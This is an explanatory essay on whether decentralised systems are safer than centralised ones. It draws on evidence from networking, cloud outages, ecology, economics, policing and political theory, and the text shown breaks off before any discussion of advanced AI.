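# Are decentralised systems safer than centralised ones? The evidence from biology, economics and politics, and how far it applies to advanced AI

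## What is being compared: kinds of decentralisation and kinds of safety

Decentralisation means moving the power to decide from one body to many. The French were using the word "centralisation" by the 1790s, for the administration that followed the Revolution, and "décentralisation" by the 1820s. Economists have since applied both words to markets and state planning, managers to firms, and engineers to communication networks. In all these fields, and by analogy in ecology, some writers claim that a system with many independent parts survives shocks better and invents more than one with a single centre in charge.

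The claim that decentralised systems are safer is hard to test as it stands, because "decentralised" and "safe" each cover several properties that need not occur together. So two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it supports the claim.

A decision centre is a person, body or unit that can act without another's permission, such as a household, a firm or a town council. A decentralised system has many decision centres, none of which can command the rest. In a centralised system, one decision centre can command or veto the others. Many decentralised systems are also polycentric, meaning their centres work under some shared rules, as firms do under contract law. The extreme case of centralisation is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

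### Four things that "decentralised" can mean

Someone who calls a system decentralised may have any of these in mind:

- how many decision centres it has
- how different they are from one another
- how strongly they are linked
- how far the authority of each one reaches.

The number of decision centres is the easiest feature to count, but it reveals little else about a system. A thousand farmers who all plant the same variety of potato are a thousand decision centres, but their crop is a monoculture, a population of near-identical units, regardless of how many units there are or who owns them. The links between centres also vary independently of their number. A system of a thousand centres may or may not have modularity, which means that it divides into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Centres also differ in how many people their authority covers.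 A town council's mistake binds one town and a national government's mistake binds the country, and the same is true of their corrections. A decision can also affect people outside the authority of the centre that made it. A town that empties its sewage into a river has no power over the towns downstream, but it pollutes their water. Economists call this a spillover, a cost or benefit of one centre's decision that falls on others.

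The internet shows that a system can have some of these properties without having others. At the start of 2026 it consisted of about 77,900 separately run networks, belonging to telephone companies, universities, firms and government departments (Huston, *BGP in 2025*, 2026). Their routers all use the Border Gateway Protocol. Each router announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours select the best path they are offered and pass it on. No network has an authoritative map of the whole internet, because the paths a router learns depend on its position. Each operator decides what its own network announces but has no say over what the others announce.

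Routing is therefore about as decentralised as any large system in daily use, both by number and by reach of authority. It is also polycentric, since it works only because everyone follows the protocol and no two networks use the same addresses. It has spillovers too. An operator who splits its addresses into many small announcements can steer its own traffic more easily, but every other operator's routers carry the extra load. Huston compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by overusing it, and finds that restraint rests largely on enlightened self-interest. The links are also spread unevenly. Only about 11,400 of the networks carry traffic for others, and the average path between networks shortened again during 2025, which Huston takes as a sign of increasing centrality.

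The cloud services that run on top of this routing are, by contrast, concentrated in a few companies. Many firms now rent computers and storage from cloud providers instead of owning them. Synergy Research Group estimates, reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), give Amazon Web Services (AWS) 26% of that market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, for a total of 61%. A bank that rents from one of them is still its own decision centre, because it sets its own prices and chooses its own borrowers, but it now shares a supplier with many other banks.

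Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* that a cloud provider is usually not centralised in the engineering sense, because it spreads its equipment over many sites and keeps spares for whatever might break. Yet it generally relies on a single body of code, a few kinds of hardware and one set of administrative practices, and a fault in any of these could cause a widespread failure. Nottingham adds, in the providers' favour, that several of them compete, so much depends on how easily a customer can switch or use two at once.

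### Baran's three networks

The classic drawing of these differences comes from Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack, and compared three layouts. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, forming a star, so destroying the hub cuts off all communication between stations. A decentralised network, in Baran's sense, joins several stars into a larger star, with an extra link or so to form a loop. It does not always depend on a single point, but losing a few hubs can still break it. A distributed network is a mesh with no hub, in which each station connects to its neighbours and messages can travel around the damage.

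Baran then simulated attacks on a mesh of 324 stations. With roughly three times the minimum number of links needed to join the stations, the mesh withstood very heavy attacks and lost little beyond the stations the enemy destroyed. Adding more links helped little. The mesh held up as attacks grew heavier, but past a certain level it fell apart quickly.

Baran's terms describe how a network is wired, which can differ from who controls it. An air force could command every station in a perfect mesh from one office. The reverse also happens. Email began as a service anyone could run, and the standards still allow it, but Nottingham describes how the growing work of fighting spam has pushed users towards a few large providers. A decentralised system has many decision centres, whatever the shape of its links, so it is not the same as Baran's "decentralised" network.

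### Five meanings of "safe"

Kunze, Striebel and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability*, treat stability as a family of measures. Resistance is how little a system changes when a shock hits it, recovery is how fast and how fully it returns afterwards, and temporal stability is how little it varies over time. Two further meanings of safety matter for banks and states: low risk to each part, and low risk of systemic failure, which is the failure of the whole system rather than just some of its parts.

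A change that improves one of these can worsen another. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which microbial communities with more species resisted warming less well but varied less over time. One possible reason for the weaker resistance is that the species that grow best may also tolerate disturbance worst. The communities varied less because species respond to changing conditions at different times, so when one declines another often rises. Individual populations may fluctuate more in a diverse community than in one with fewer species, while the total stays level. This helps an animal that can eat any of the species but can harm one that depends on a single species.

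Risk to the parts and risk to the whole can also move in opposite directions. In an invented example, two farmers can each absorb a loss of up to five sacks of grain a year. Each year, each farm independently has a 9% chance of losing six sacks and a 1% chance of losing twelve. If each farmer bears the loss alone, each is ruined in 10% of years, and both are ruined together in 1%. If they split all losses equally, a single six-sack loss takes three sacks from each, which they can bear. But a twelve-sack loss on either farm, or six-sack losses on both, takes at least six from each and ruins both. Sharing therefore cuts each farmer's yearly risk of ruin from 10% to 2.8%, but raises the risk that the village loses both farms at once from 1% to 2.8%. Whether sharing is safer overall depends on whether someone else could feed the village if both farms failed.

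A system's safety also depends on the threat. Baran planned for an enemy who picks targets. The cloud failures in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. A network that can keep working after losing half its buildings may still have the same bug in all of them.

### Shared failure and contagion

Many parts of a system can fail together in two ways, which need different remedies. In a shared failure, several parts fail at once because they have the same weakness or are hit by the same shock. In contagion, failure spreads from one part to another through the links between them.

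The Google Cloud outage in London on 20 October 2026 was a shared failure for the banks it affected, because they were disrupted through a common supplier and not by one another. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that after what Google called a "power event" in one of its three London zones, customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card for several hours, while some customers of Lloyds and HSBC had trouble logging in. A firm that thought it had a backup might have found that the backup used the same supplier.

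Extra parts protect against failure only to the extent that they fail independently. Baran (1962) states in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that if disturbances strike each added element independently, steadily adding elements can increase reliability exponentially. If each of *n* backups fails independently with probability *p*, all of them fail together with probability *pⁿ*, so three backups with a one-in-ten chance of failure each leave a risk of one in a thousand. If a common cause can also disable all of them with probability *c*, the risk becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*, which cannot fall below *c* however many backups there are. If *c* is one in a hundred, the three backups fail together about eleven times as often as before, and using a hundred backups would barely reduce the risk.

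The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is an example of contagion. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a program that kept the network addresses of a database service up to date. AWS ran three independent copies of this program at separate sites, so that losing one site would not stop the updates. A slow copy overwrote the current list of addresses with an old one, a faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date, and other systems could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread. The system that manages the physical servers relied on the database and had lost track of many of them. When it tried to re-register them all at once, the backlog overwhelmed it. New servers started without working network connections, which a health-checking program treated as an equipment fault,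 so it removed sound capacity from service. The main event ended about fourteen and a half hours after the first error.

Weaker links or firmer barriers between those services would have helped AWS, but not two banks with the same supplier, which needed different suppliers. Real failures often combine a shared flaw with spread through links. For the Microsoft outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, which users reported from 74 countries and territories, CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists both a hidden defect in Windows and a surge of traffic as one service switched to its backups.

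After its own outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide. AWS could order this in a day because it is one company, but nobody has the authority to order such a change across the internet's 77,900 networks. Authority over every region can spread an error to all of them, but it can also spread the repair, which is one reason it is hard to say in general whether wide authority makes a system safer.

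### Why innovation is a separate outcome

Evidence that decentralisation helps a system survive is not evidence that it helps the system innovate, or vice versa, although popular arguments for decentralisation tend to present the two together. Innovations can lower risk, as vaccines do, or raise it, as new weapons do, and some do both at different times. AWS had automated its address records so that the service could recover from faults without waiting for a person, but a defect in that automation caused the outage. Innovating a lot therefore does not by itself make a system safer, and a system that rarely fails may be innovating very little.

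### What kinds of evidence exist

Ecologists can run controlled experiments. Kunze and colleagues grew five species of diatom, a single-celled alga, alone and in mixtures of two, four and five. They warmed some cultures gradually, made the temperature of others swing daily, did both to a third set and kept a fourth at a constant temperature. Since the researchers chose what each flask received, they can attribute consistent differences between flasks to those choices. The results are harder to apply outside the flask, and especially to human institutions, because algae have no owners or laws and cannot renegotiate.

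Researchers can't randomly assign constitutions or banking rules to countries, so economists and political scientists look for natural experiments, in which an outside event gives similar places different rules. For example, a new border may cut through a region, or a reform may reach some districts years before others. If the places were alike beforehand, a later difference between them probably comes from the rule. Good cases are rare, and each concerns one rule in one setting. Comparisons across many countries cover a wider range of cases but give weaker evidence, because countries with divided power also differ from others in wealth, size and history, and because disasters are so rare that two or three cases can decide the result. These comparisons are more useful for refuting a sweeping claim than for establishing one.

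Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, which is useful when intuition is poor, as it was before the ecologist Robert May's 1972 result on the stability of large random systems. But their results need checking, because they can change when the assumptions do. In Baran's model, the mesh did so well because every station could use any surviving path. It performed much worse when he allowed only three preset paths between each pair of stations. Kunze and colleagues ran a model alongside their experiments on living cultures. When all the simulated species preferred the same temperature, the stabilising effect of mixing them grew with every species added. When the species differed and competed strongly, the pattern became erratic. In the living cultures, the effect was largest in mixtures of two species.

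There are three competing views of the evidence. The first is that control should be dispersed, because knowledge of local conditions is spread among many people, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, and because independent centres try more things and confine each mistake to a smaller area. The second is that control should be centralised, because only an authority over the whole system can restrain harmful spillovers and make everyone act together in an emergency. The third is that the number of centres matters less than how alike they are, how they are linked and whether anyone can undo an error.

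## The case for dispersing decisions

The case for dispersing control rests on four arguments made for different purposes. Friedrich Hayek was attacking central economic planning, James Scott was explaining why large state schemes fail, Elinor Ostrom was questioning plans to merge police departments, and James Madison was defending the proposed US Constitution. Each argument gives a reason to expect a different kind of safety from dispersed control.

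### Local knowledge and the price of tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, observes that nobody has all the facts an economy depends on. He grants that a body of experts may have the best general knowledge, such as that of the sciences, but other knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a machine that its owner is not fully using, a surplus stock, or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know these facts, which often hold only briefly. A planning office would have to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality, although those differences may matter to a decision.

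However, the person on the spot does not know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's solution is the price. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of it has disappeared or because someone has found a profitable new use for it.

1. The few people who know of the change act on it. They bid for tin from other sources, and its price rises.
2. Other users, who know nothing of the cause, find that tin costs more and use less of it.
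3. Some of them switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer and dearer, so the users of those substitutes economise or switch as well.
4. Anyone who notices one of the resulting gaps can profit by filling it from another source, and the makers of everything that contains tin adjust in the same way.

A cannery owner (not one of Hayek's examples) needs to know only that tin has become more expensive compared with glass, not whether the cause was a flooded mine or a new factory. A planner who wanted to save the same amount of tin by order would have to find out how much every user could spare and what each would lose by sparing it. In Hayek's market nobody collects this information, because each user acts on their own part of it.

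Hayek claims only that users "move in the right direction", and concedes that the mechanism works less well as prices become more rigid. Another weakness is that users who cannot see why a price has risen will respond the same way whether the cause is a false rumour or the loss of a mine.

Hayek's tin example is mainly an argument about recovery, since people adapt to a shock without waiting for instructions. He also uses this kind of adaptation to explain temporal stability, arguing that national totals look steady because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. These adjustments don't protect the supplier who failed, or a cannery that cannot afford the new price.

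### Fit to local conditions: the German forests

A central office that cannot gather local knowledge may act without it. James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued 2020) with the example of the state forests of Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much timber each forest would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot to mark every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. They counted the trees by subtracting the nails left over from the number they started with. Mathematicians calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree of each size, so a forester could use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

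The foresters then made the forest resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. About three-quarters of the species in the old forests had been broadleaf, but the new forests were largely conifers, above all Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and has valuable wood. Foresters originally saw spruce as a way to revive overused mixed forests, but the first crop reversed the decline in the wood supply and was so profitable that few of them returned to mixed planting.

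A crop could take eighty years to mature, so the trouble was slow to appear. Many pure stands that had grown excellently in the first generation did much worse in the second. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes puts the loss at 20 to 30% of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. According to Scott, the first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and foresters prevented its renewal by clearing away dead wood and litter. Trees of one age and species were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialise in spruce. Peasants had suffered much sooner, because they lost the grazing, food and medicines that the mixed forest had given them. These losses did not appear in the tables, which covered only timber.

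The case supports the idea that dispersal improves resistance to storms and pests and keeps yields stable over a very long period, but the evidence is weaker than the story suggests. The 20 to 30% figure compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it does not show that the old forest would have produced more timber. It is also unclear whether villagers would have managed the forest better, since planned and unplanned felling had already degraded many of the old stands. In a London Review of Books review, the economist Paul Seabright found Scott's account of such failures compelling but complained that Scott seemed unaware of the biases that come with storytelling.

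State ownership may not have been decisive either. Scott notes that commercial and bureaucratic reasoning coincided in these forests, and a private company that measured only timber could have planted the same spruce. That may be why Scott resisted comparison with Hayek, although according to the introduction to an *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* on the Schumacher Center's website, he corroborates Hayek's point about central planning. The forests are good evidence against managing something complicated by one number, but only indirect evidence about who should manage it.

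### Many police departments in one city

For much of the twentieth century, American reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments around large cities, expecting big departments to be cheaper and more professional. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued in 1961 that a metropolitan area with many independent authorities need not be chaotic. The authorities might compete, sign contracts with one another and take their disputes to some central body. They called this arrangement polycentric, and considered whether any particular area worked that way an empirical question.

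Elinor Ostrom, who later shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, set out to answer that question for the police. When Indianapolis merged with its surrounding county, some towns kept their own services. In the first study, according to Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*, Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared policing in three of these towns with policing in three similar city neighbourhoods. The small forces did better on most measures and about as well on the rest.

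A harder test followed in Chicago and two poor, self-governing Black villages, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, each with several thousand people. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker surveyed residents of the villages and of three Chicago neighbourhoods chosen to match. Chicago had one of the best-financed police forces in the country and gave recruits 31 weeks of training. The villages relied heavily on part-time officers paid $1.60 an hour, and one lieutenant usually patrolled in his own car to save money.

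| | Two villages | Three Chicago neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly police spending per area | about $40,000 | over $500,000 (estimate) |
| Not a victim of crime in the past year | 75% | 74% |
| Do not stay at home for fear of crime | 58% | 45% |
| Police came within five minutes | 60% | 48% |
| Believe police treat everyone equally | 46% | 18% |
| Believe police do not take bribes | 37% | 21% |

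Ostrom and Whitaker judged policing in the villages better on seven of the survey's fifteen measures and about equal on the other eight, though the villages spent about 7% as much.

Ostrom (1976) argues in *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale* that size saves money when a producer can spread a large fixed cost, such as an expensive laboratory, over many units. But most police agencies spend 80 to 90% of their budgets on staff, so a department that wants more patrols must hire more officers, and then more supervisors. Patrol officers also depend on residents to report crimes and help solve them, and residents of a large city may be less inclined to do so. Ostrom therefore recommends large agencies for laboratories, training and organised crime, and small or medium-sized ones for daily patrol.

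The Chicago comparison has limits, some of which Ostrom and Whitaker point out. It covers five neighbourhoods, and its response-time figures come from only 74 people. Most of the measures are residents' reports or opinions. The villages also relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, so their budgets understate what their policing cost. But the gap in spending is probably too wide for the sheriff's help to explain fully. The result also fits a larger study of 102 departments, in which smaller forces gave equal or better service for similar or lower spending.

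Community policing was a later attempt to apply this lesson, and it was widely adopted. In *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016) report that later research has found it generally ineffective, which they blame on the strategic interplay between federal, state and local police. If they are right, a programme that brings officers closer to residents may not reproduce the benefits of a police department that answers to those residents.

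Ostrom's studies are mostly evidence about low risk to each part, because they measured how well departments served the residents of each place in ordinary times. They did not test how the departments coped with a disaster. Ostrom and colleagues also found little literal duplication. In their survey of 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people.

Separate agencies can investigate one another. Ostrom (1974), in *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, observes that in a single department, the people who receive a complaint about corruption may be part of the corruption. She gives the example of New York, where the police worked under strict central discipline and a 400-page rule book, yet an official inquiry found extensive corruption at all levels. She argues that the tight control, if anything, helped the corruption continue by reducing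 exposure to outside investigators.

### Rival offices as a limit on power

James Madison had applied the same reasoning to a whole government in 1788. In *Federalist* No. 51, one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US constitution, he asked how to stop one branch of government from taking over the others. He thought written boundaries would not be enough, because ambitious people would ignore them. He saw elections as the main safeguard, but thought experience had shown that more were needed.

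Madison's solution was to give the holders of each office both the means and a motive to resist encroachment by the others. The means are powers such as the president's veto over legislation. The motive is self-interest, because officials' own interests are tied to the rights of their office, so a senator who wants to remain important will defend the Senate. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Since he expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, he wanted it split into two chambers chosen in different ways. Dividing power between the states and the federal government added further protection. He also expected the great variety of interests and religious sects in society to make it hard for any one majority to form and oppress the rest.

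This is an argument about systemic failure, if that includes one person or faction capturing an entire state. Someone who cites both Madison and Hayek in favour of "decentralisation" is recommending two different arrangements. Hayek's tin users can each act without asking anyone, so the system adapts quickly, while Madison's offices often need one another's consent, which makes it harder to do harm but also harder to do anything quickly.

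Madison's mechanism also depends on officials being loyal to their office. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians are more loyal to their party than to their office, and that the branches therefore check each other much less when one party controls them all.

### Could planners use prices too?

The most direct challenge to Hayek came from socialist economists who accepted that an economy needs prices. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that if the state owns all the land and machinery, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices and planners cannot tell which way of making something is cheapest. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 and 1937 that planners could find the prices by trial and error. People would still choose what to buy and where to work. A central board would set the prices of materials and machines, and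 tell factory managers to use the cheapest combination of them and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of a material that ran short and lower the price if stocks piled up. Abba Lerner developed the same pricing rule in *The Economics of Control* (1944).

Lange's scheme handles the tin example better than one might expect. The board would see stocks of tin falling and raise the price. Like the tin users in Hayek's example, it would not need to know why stocks were falling.

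Hayek wrote the 1945 essay partly to rebut Lange, whom he had already answered at length in 1940. He replied that a board would revise its prices at intervals and for broad classes of goods, while traders can agree a different price for each place, quality and hour. He also argued that keeping costs down is a constant struggle, and that managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs. A board that orders a manager to use the cheapest method cannot easily check whether he has found it. In a competitive market, a rival who finds a cheaper method can undercut him.

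The second reply seems stronger, because a board could more easily speed up its price changes than discover methods that nobody has tried. No country has adopted Lange's scheme in full, so the dispute over it remains largely theoretical. Both sides also accepted some dispersal of decisions, since Lange left many to managers, workers and consumers.

### Law, contracts and harms without a price

Another objection is that markets are less decentralised than they look. A cannery owner who pays in advance for tin relies on a court to make the seller deliver, and on the police to stop anyone from stealing it. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework and distinguished general rules, known in advance, from orders about what to produce. Ostrom likewise held that purely voluntary arrangements break down in groups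 too large for everyone to meet face to face, because some people refuse to contribute. She added that officials with the power to compel people can also use it to ignore them, which is close to Madison's worry. These writers therefore defend a polycentric system, in which someone has to enforce the shared rules.

Prices also leave out harmful spillovers. If a tin smelter can pollute a river for free, the price of tin will be too low, and buyers who respond sensibly to that price will use too much tin. The German foresters made a similar mistake by relying on timber yield, which left out the soil and the villagers' grazing. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek conceded that something other than the price system must regulate behaviour in cases such as deforestation and factory smoke. Defenders of markets often propose a tax equal to the damage, which would leave each smelter free to find its own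 way of polluting less. But someone has to estimate the damage and collect the tax, and they need authority over the smelter even if the pollution harms people in another town or country.

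## The case for central authority

The case for central authority is strongest where one decision centre's choice determines what happens to the others, as when an upstream town pollutes the river of the town below it. Its defenders can point to successes, such as the few large Canadian banks that survived the Depression while thousands of small American ones closed. But their main arguments are theoretical and concern harms that cross borders, protection that is only as good as its weakest contributor, and dangerous acts that need only one willing person.

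### Oates's theorem and its conditions

The argument about harms that cross borders starts from a result in favour of decentralisation, the decentralisation theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates stated in 1972. It compares giving each town the amount of a local service, such as street lighting, that suits its residents best with having a central government supply the same amount everywhere. If one town wants ten lamps to a street and another wants four, a national standard of seven suits neither.

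Oates concluded that local provision leaves people at least as well off as uniform central provision, and usually better off, as long as central provision saves no money and there are no spillovers between towns. *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*, by Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues, quotes both conditions from Oates's book. Ostrom's police laboratories, which are cheaper to share, do not meet the first condition, and polluted rivers do not meet the second. Defenders of central authority can also object that central provision need not be uniform. A national government might supply ten lamps in one town and four in the other, although by Hayek's argument it would struggle to find out who wanted what.

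Suppose that a hypothetical plant to treat an upstream town's sewage would cost $6 million a year. The town's own residents would gain $4 million a year from it, and a town downstream would gain $5 million as a spillover. The total benefit of $9 million exceeds the cost, but an upstream council that counts only its own voters will not spend $6 million to gain $4 million. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe Oates's remedy, the matching grant. The central government pays part of the cost, and its share rises with the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders. If it pays five-ninths here, the upstream town spends about $2.7 million to gain $4 million and builds the plant. The council still makes the decision, but the other $3.3 million has to come from a government that can tax both towns.

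Without such grants, central provision can still be the wrong choice, because a uniform service gives some towns too much and others too little. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate that weighs this loss against the loss from towns ignoring their effects on their neighbours. In the model, local control is better when these spillovers are weak, and central control is better when they are strong.

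It is hard to measure how much towns neglect their neighbours. A river may be dirtier near a border because many people settled there, and the border may be there for the same reason. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, avoided this problem by studying Brazil, where counties split so often that their number grew from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. When a county splits, a stretch of river that ran through its middle may end up next to a border. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compared the same places before and after a split, using 5,989 readings from 372 pairs of monitoring stations.

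Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3% with each kilometre closer to the point where the river left the county, and by 3% with each extra border between two stations. Satellite pictures of lights at night suggest this may be because counties allowed more people to settle by the river in their downstream parts, where the sewage would soon flow into another county. Counties don't split at random, but the pattern did not appear in the years before a split, which makes it more likely that the new borders caused it. In the United States, Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, linked free riding by states that enforce the Clean Water Act themselves to a 4% fall in water quality. Lipscomb and Mobarak report that Sigman estimated the downstream cost at $17 million a year.

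These harms are real but modest, and they must be weighed against whatever people gained from local control. The Brazilian counties were also already under a national government, which set minimum standards by law. But the counties controlled zoning and could fine polluters, and they had most reason to use those powers where their own residents would benefit. To stop the spillover, the national government would have had to take over local enforcement or at least monitor it closely, which requires much more power than setting a standard.

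### Bargains, courts and parties

Towns may be able to deal with spillovers themselves. In the sewage example, treatment would cost the upstream town $2 million more than its own residents would gain, but the downstream town would gain $5 million, so both would be better off if the downstream town paid the upstream town an amount between those figures to treat the sewage. Alternatively, a liability rule could let the downstream town sue for its $5 million of harm. Leaving the sewage untreated would then cost the upstream town $9 million ($5 million in damages plus its own residents' $4 million loss), while treating it would cost $6 million.

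Brazil has moved towards bargaining by encouraging committees for whole river basins, and Lipscomb and Mobarak found smaller border effects where cooperation was easier. But bargains get harder to reach as the number of parties grows, because each can wait for the others to pay. Liability is also a form of shared authority, because it needs a court that can bind both towns, but that court needs far less power than a government that runs every sewage plant. Between countries there may be no such court, since the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

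Some economists have described conditions in which nobody needs to bargain. In *Think Locally, Act Locally*, Ogawa and Wildasin (2009) modelled towns that tax mobile capital, such as factories, whose pollution also reaches neighbouring towns. Such towns usually set taxes too low for fear that the factories will leave. In this model, each town also has a reason to set taxes higher, because a factory would harm it less if it moved next door, and the two distortions can cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that results like this are exceptions.

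Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues offer a more practical reply, arguing that elected local governments can cope with spillovers if national party leaders choose the local candidates. A leader who needs votes in both towns has a reason to drop an upstream mayor who neglects people downstream. Their data on health and education in 135 countries over 30 years support the argument, although countries with strong national parties may differ from others in ways the data don't measure. The reply is also only partial, because party leaders who can end a mayor's career are themselves a kind of central authority.

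### The lowest dyke

If one of ten towns cleans up its sewage, the river gets a little cleaner whatever the other nine do. Other kinds of protection do not add up like this. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for how the contributions of *n* people, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, determine the amount they all get.

| Rule | Amount everyone gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
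| Summation | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ* | Cutting pollution in a shared river |
| Weakest-link | the smallest *x* | A dyke that each owner builds in part |
| Best-shot | the largest *x* | The search for a vaccine |

Hirshleifer's weakest-link example is an imaginary island called Anarchia, where each resident builds the dyke along his own stretch of shore. The sea floods the whole island once it tops the lowest section of dyke, so building higher elsewhere protects nobody. One resident who is too lazy or too poor to build high enough puts the rest at risk, and an authority that can order everyone to build looks like the obvious answer.

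Hirshleifer's conclusion was less favourable to central authority. A resident who skimps on his dyke floods his own house too, so he gains less by free riding than under the summation rule. Free riding is most tempting under the best-shot rule, because one success is enough for everyone and each person can hope that someone else will provide it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments. The case for central funding may therefore be stronger for vaccine research than for the island's dykes, unless one rich country wants the vaccine enough to pay for it alone.

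A bigger problem on the island is trust. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook version in which two residents can each spend 1 on a dyke, and each receives 2 if both do. If the other resident builds with probability *q*, building brings an average net gain of 2*q* − 1, so it is worthwhile only when *q* is above one half. With ten residents and the same costs and benefits, each needs all nine of the others to build. Even if each of them is 90% likely to build, the chance that all nine will is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so a sensible resident keeps his money. An authority that everyone expects to enforce the rule would remove the doubt. It would rarely have to punish anyone, because each resident is glad to build once he is sure of the others. Someone would still have to compel or pay any residents who would gain less from a dyke than it costs them.

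Brooks replies that the other residents need not wait for them, because each can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side facing his neighbour. If two people each own half of a square island, the first can protect his half with a dyke three times as long as one side of the island, and the second can then close off his own half with two more side lengths. Together they build five side lengths, while a shared dyke around the coast would need only four. Both owners can keep dry without an authority, so in this case it only saves them a fifth of the dyke. A shared dyke can even be worse if one owner cares so little about floods that the agreed height leaves the other poorly protected.

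Countries faced a similar choice with smallpox. Each could keep vaccinating its own people indefinitely, or all of them could eliminate the disease and then stop. According to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, more than a million people a year were dying of smallpox when the eradication campaign began, and rich countries also stood to gain from ending vaccination, because the vaccine was costly and dangerous. But they could stop safely only once the virus had disappeared from every country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

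*Global Disease Eradication*, by the economist Scott Barrett (2003), uses a model to show that coordination will not always be enough to eradicate a disease, even when the world as a whole would gain. It concludes that eradication generally requires strong international institutions. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the benefits of eradicating smallpox at over 400 times the costs. Yet some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, and the campaign struggled to raise money. *Smallpox and Global Governance* explains that each donor hoped the others would pay, and quotes a history of the campaign that says success "was never a certainty".

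Even so, the campaign succeeded without an authority that could command the countries involved. The World Health Organization (WHO) could advise governments and supply vaccine, but it could not order them to act. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes D. A. Henderson, who directed the campaign, as writing that the affected countries paid most of the cost themselves, and that few spent much more than they already did on controlling the disease. Smallpox was also an unusually easy target, because its victims had a visible rash and it had no animal host. Polio, by contrast, often causes no symptoms, and it was still circulating more than three decades after governments agreed in 1988 to eradicate it.

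### When one approval is enough

A dyke fails because someone does too little, but other disasters happen because someone goes ahead with a bad idea. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modelled how organisations let such ideas through, given that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a lower office judges each project and sends the ones it likes to a higher office, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects independently, and a project that one firm rejects can go to the other, so a single approval is enough.

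If each screener approves a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*), which is 1 minus the chance that both reject it. The table shows the results for screeners who each approve a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
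| One screener | 80% | 30% |
| Polyarchy: either of two approves | 96% | 51% |
| Hierarchy: both of two approve | 64% | 9% |
| Committee: at least two of three approve | 90% | 22% |

The polyarchy and the hierarchy differ only over projects that get one approval and one rejection, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. In this example, 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones get mixed reviews. If good and bad projects are equally common and a good one gains 1, the hierarchy does better when a bad one loses more than 0.32 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.76. If only one project in ten is good, the threshold falls to about 0.08.

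If a new biscuit fails, it may cost its maker little more than the ingredients and some advertising. A project that could poison a city would do so much harm if it went wrong that the threshold hardly matters, so the model seems to support central control over dangerous activities.

However, the hierarchy in the example also rejects 36% of good projects, while the polyarchy rejects 4%. Each added level rejects more of the good projects. If ten offices in a row must approve a project, about six in a million bad projects get through, but only 11% of good ones do. When some of the good projects are vaccines or better dykes, rejecting them also leads to deaths.

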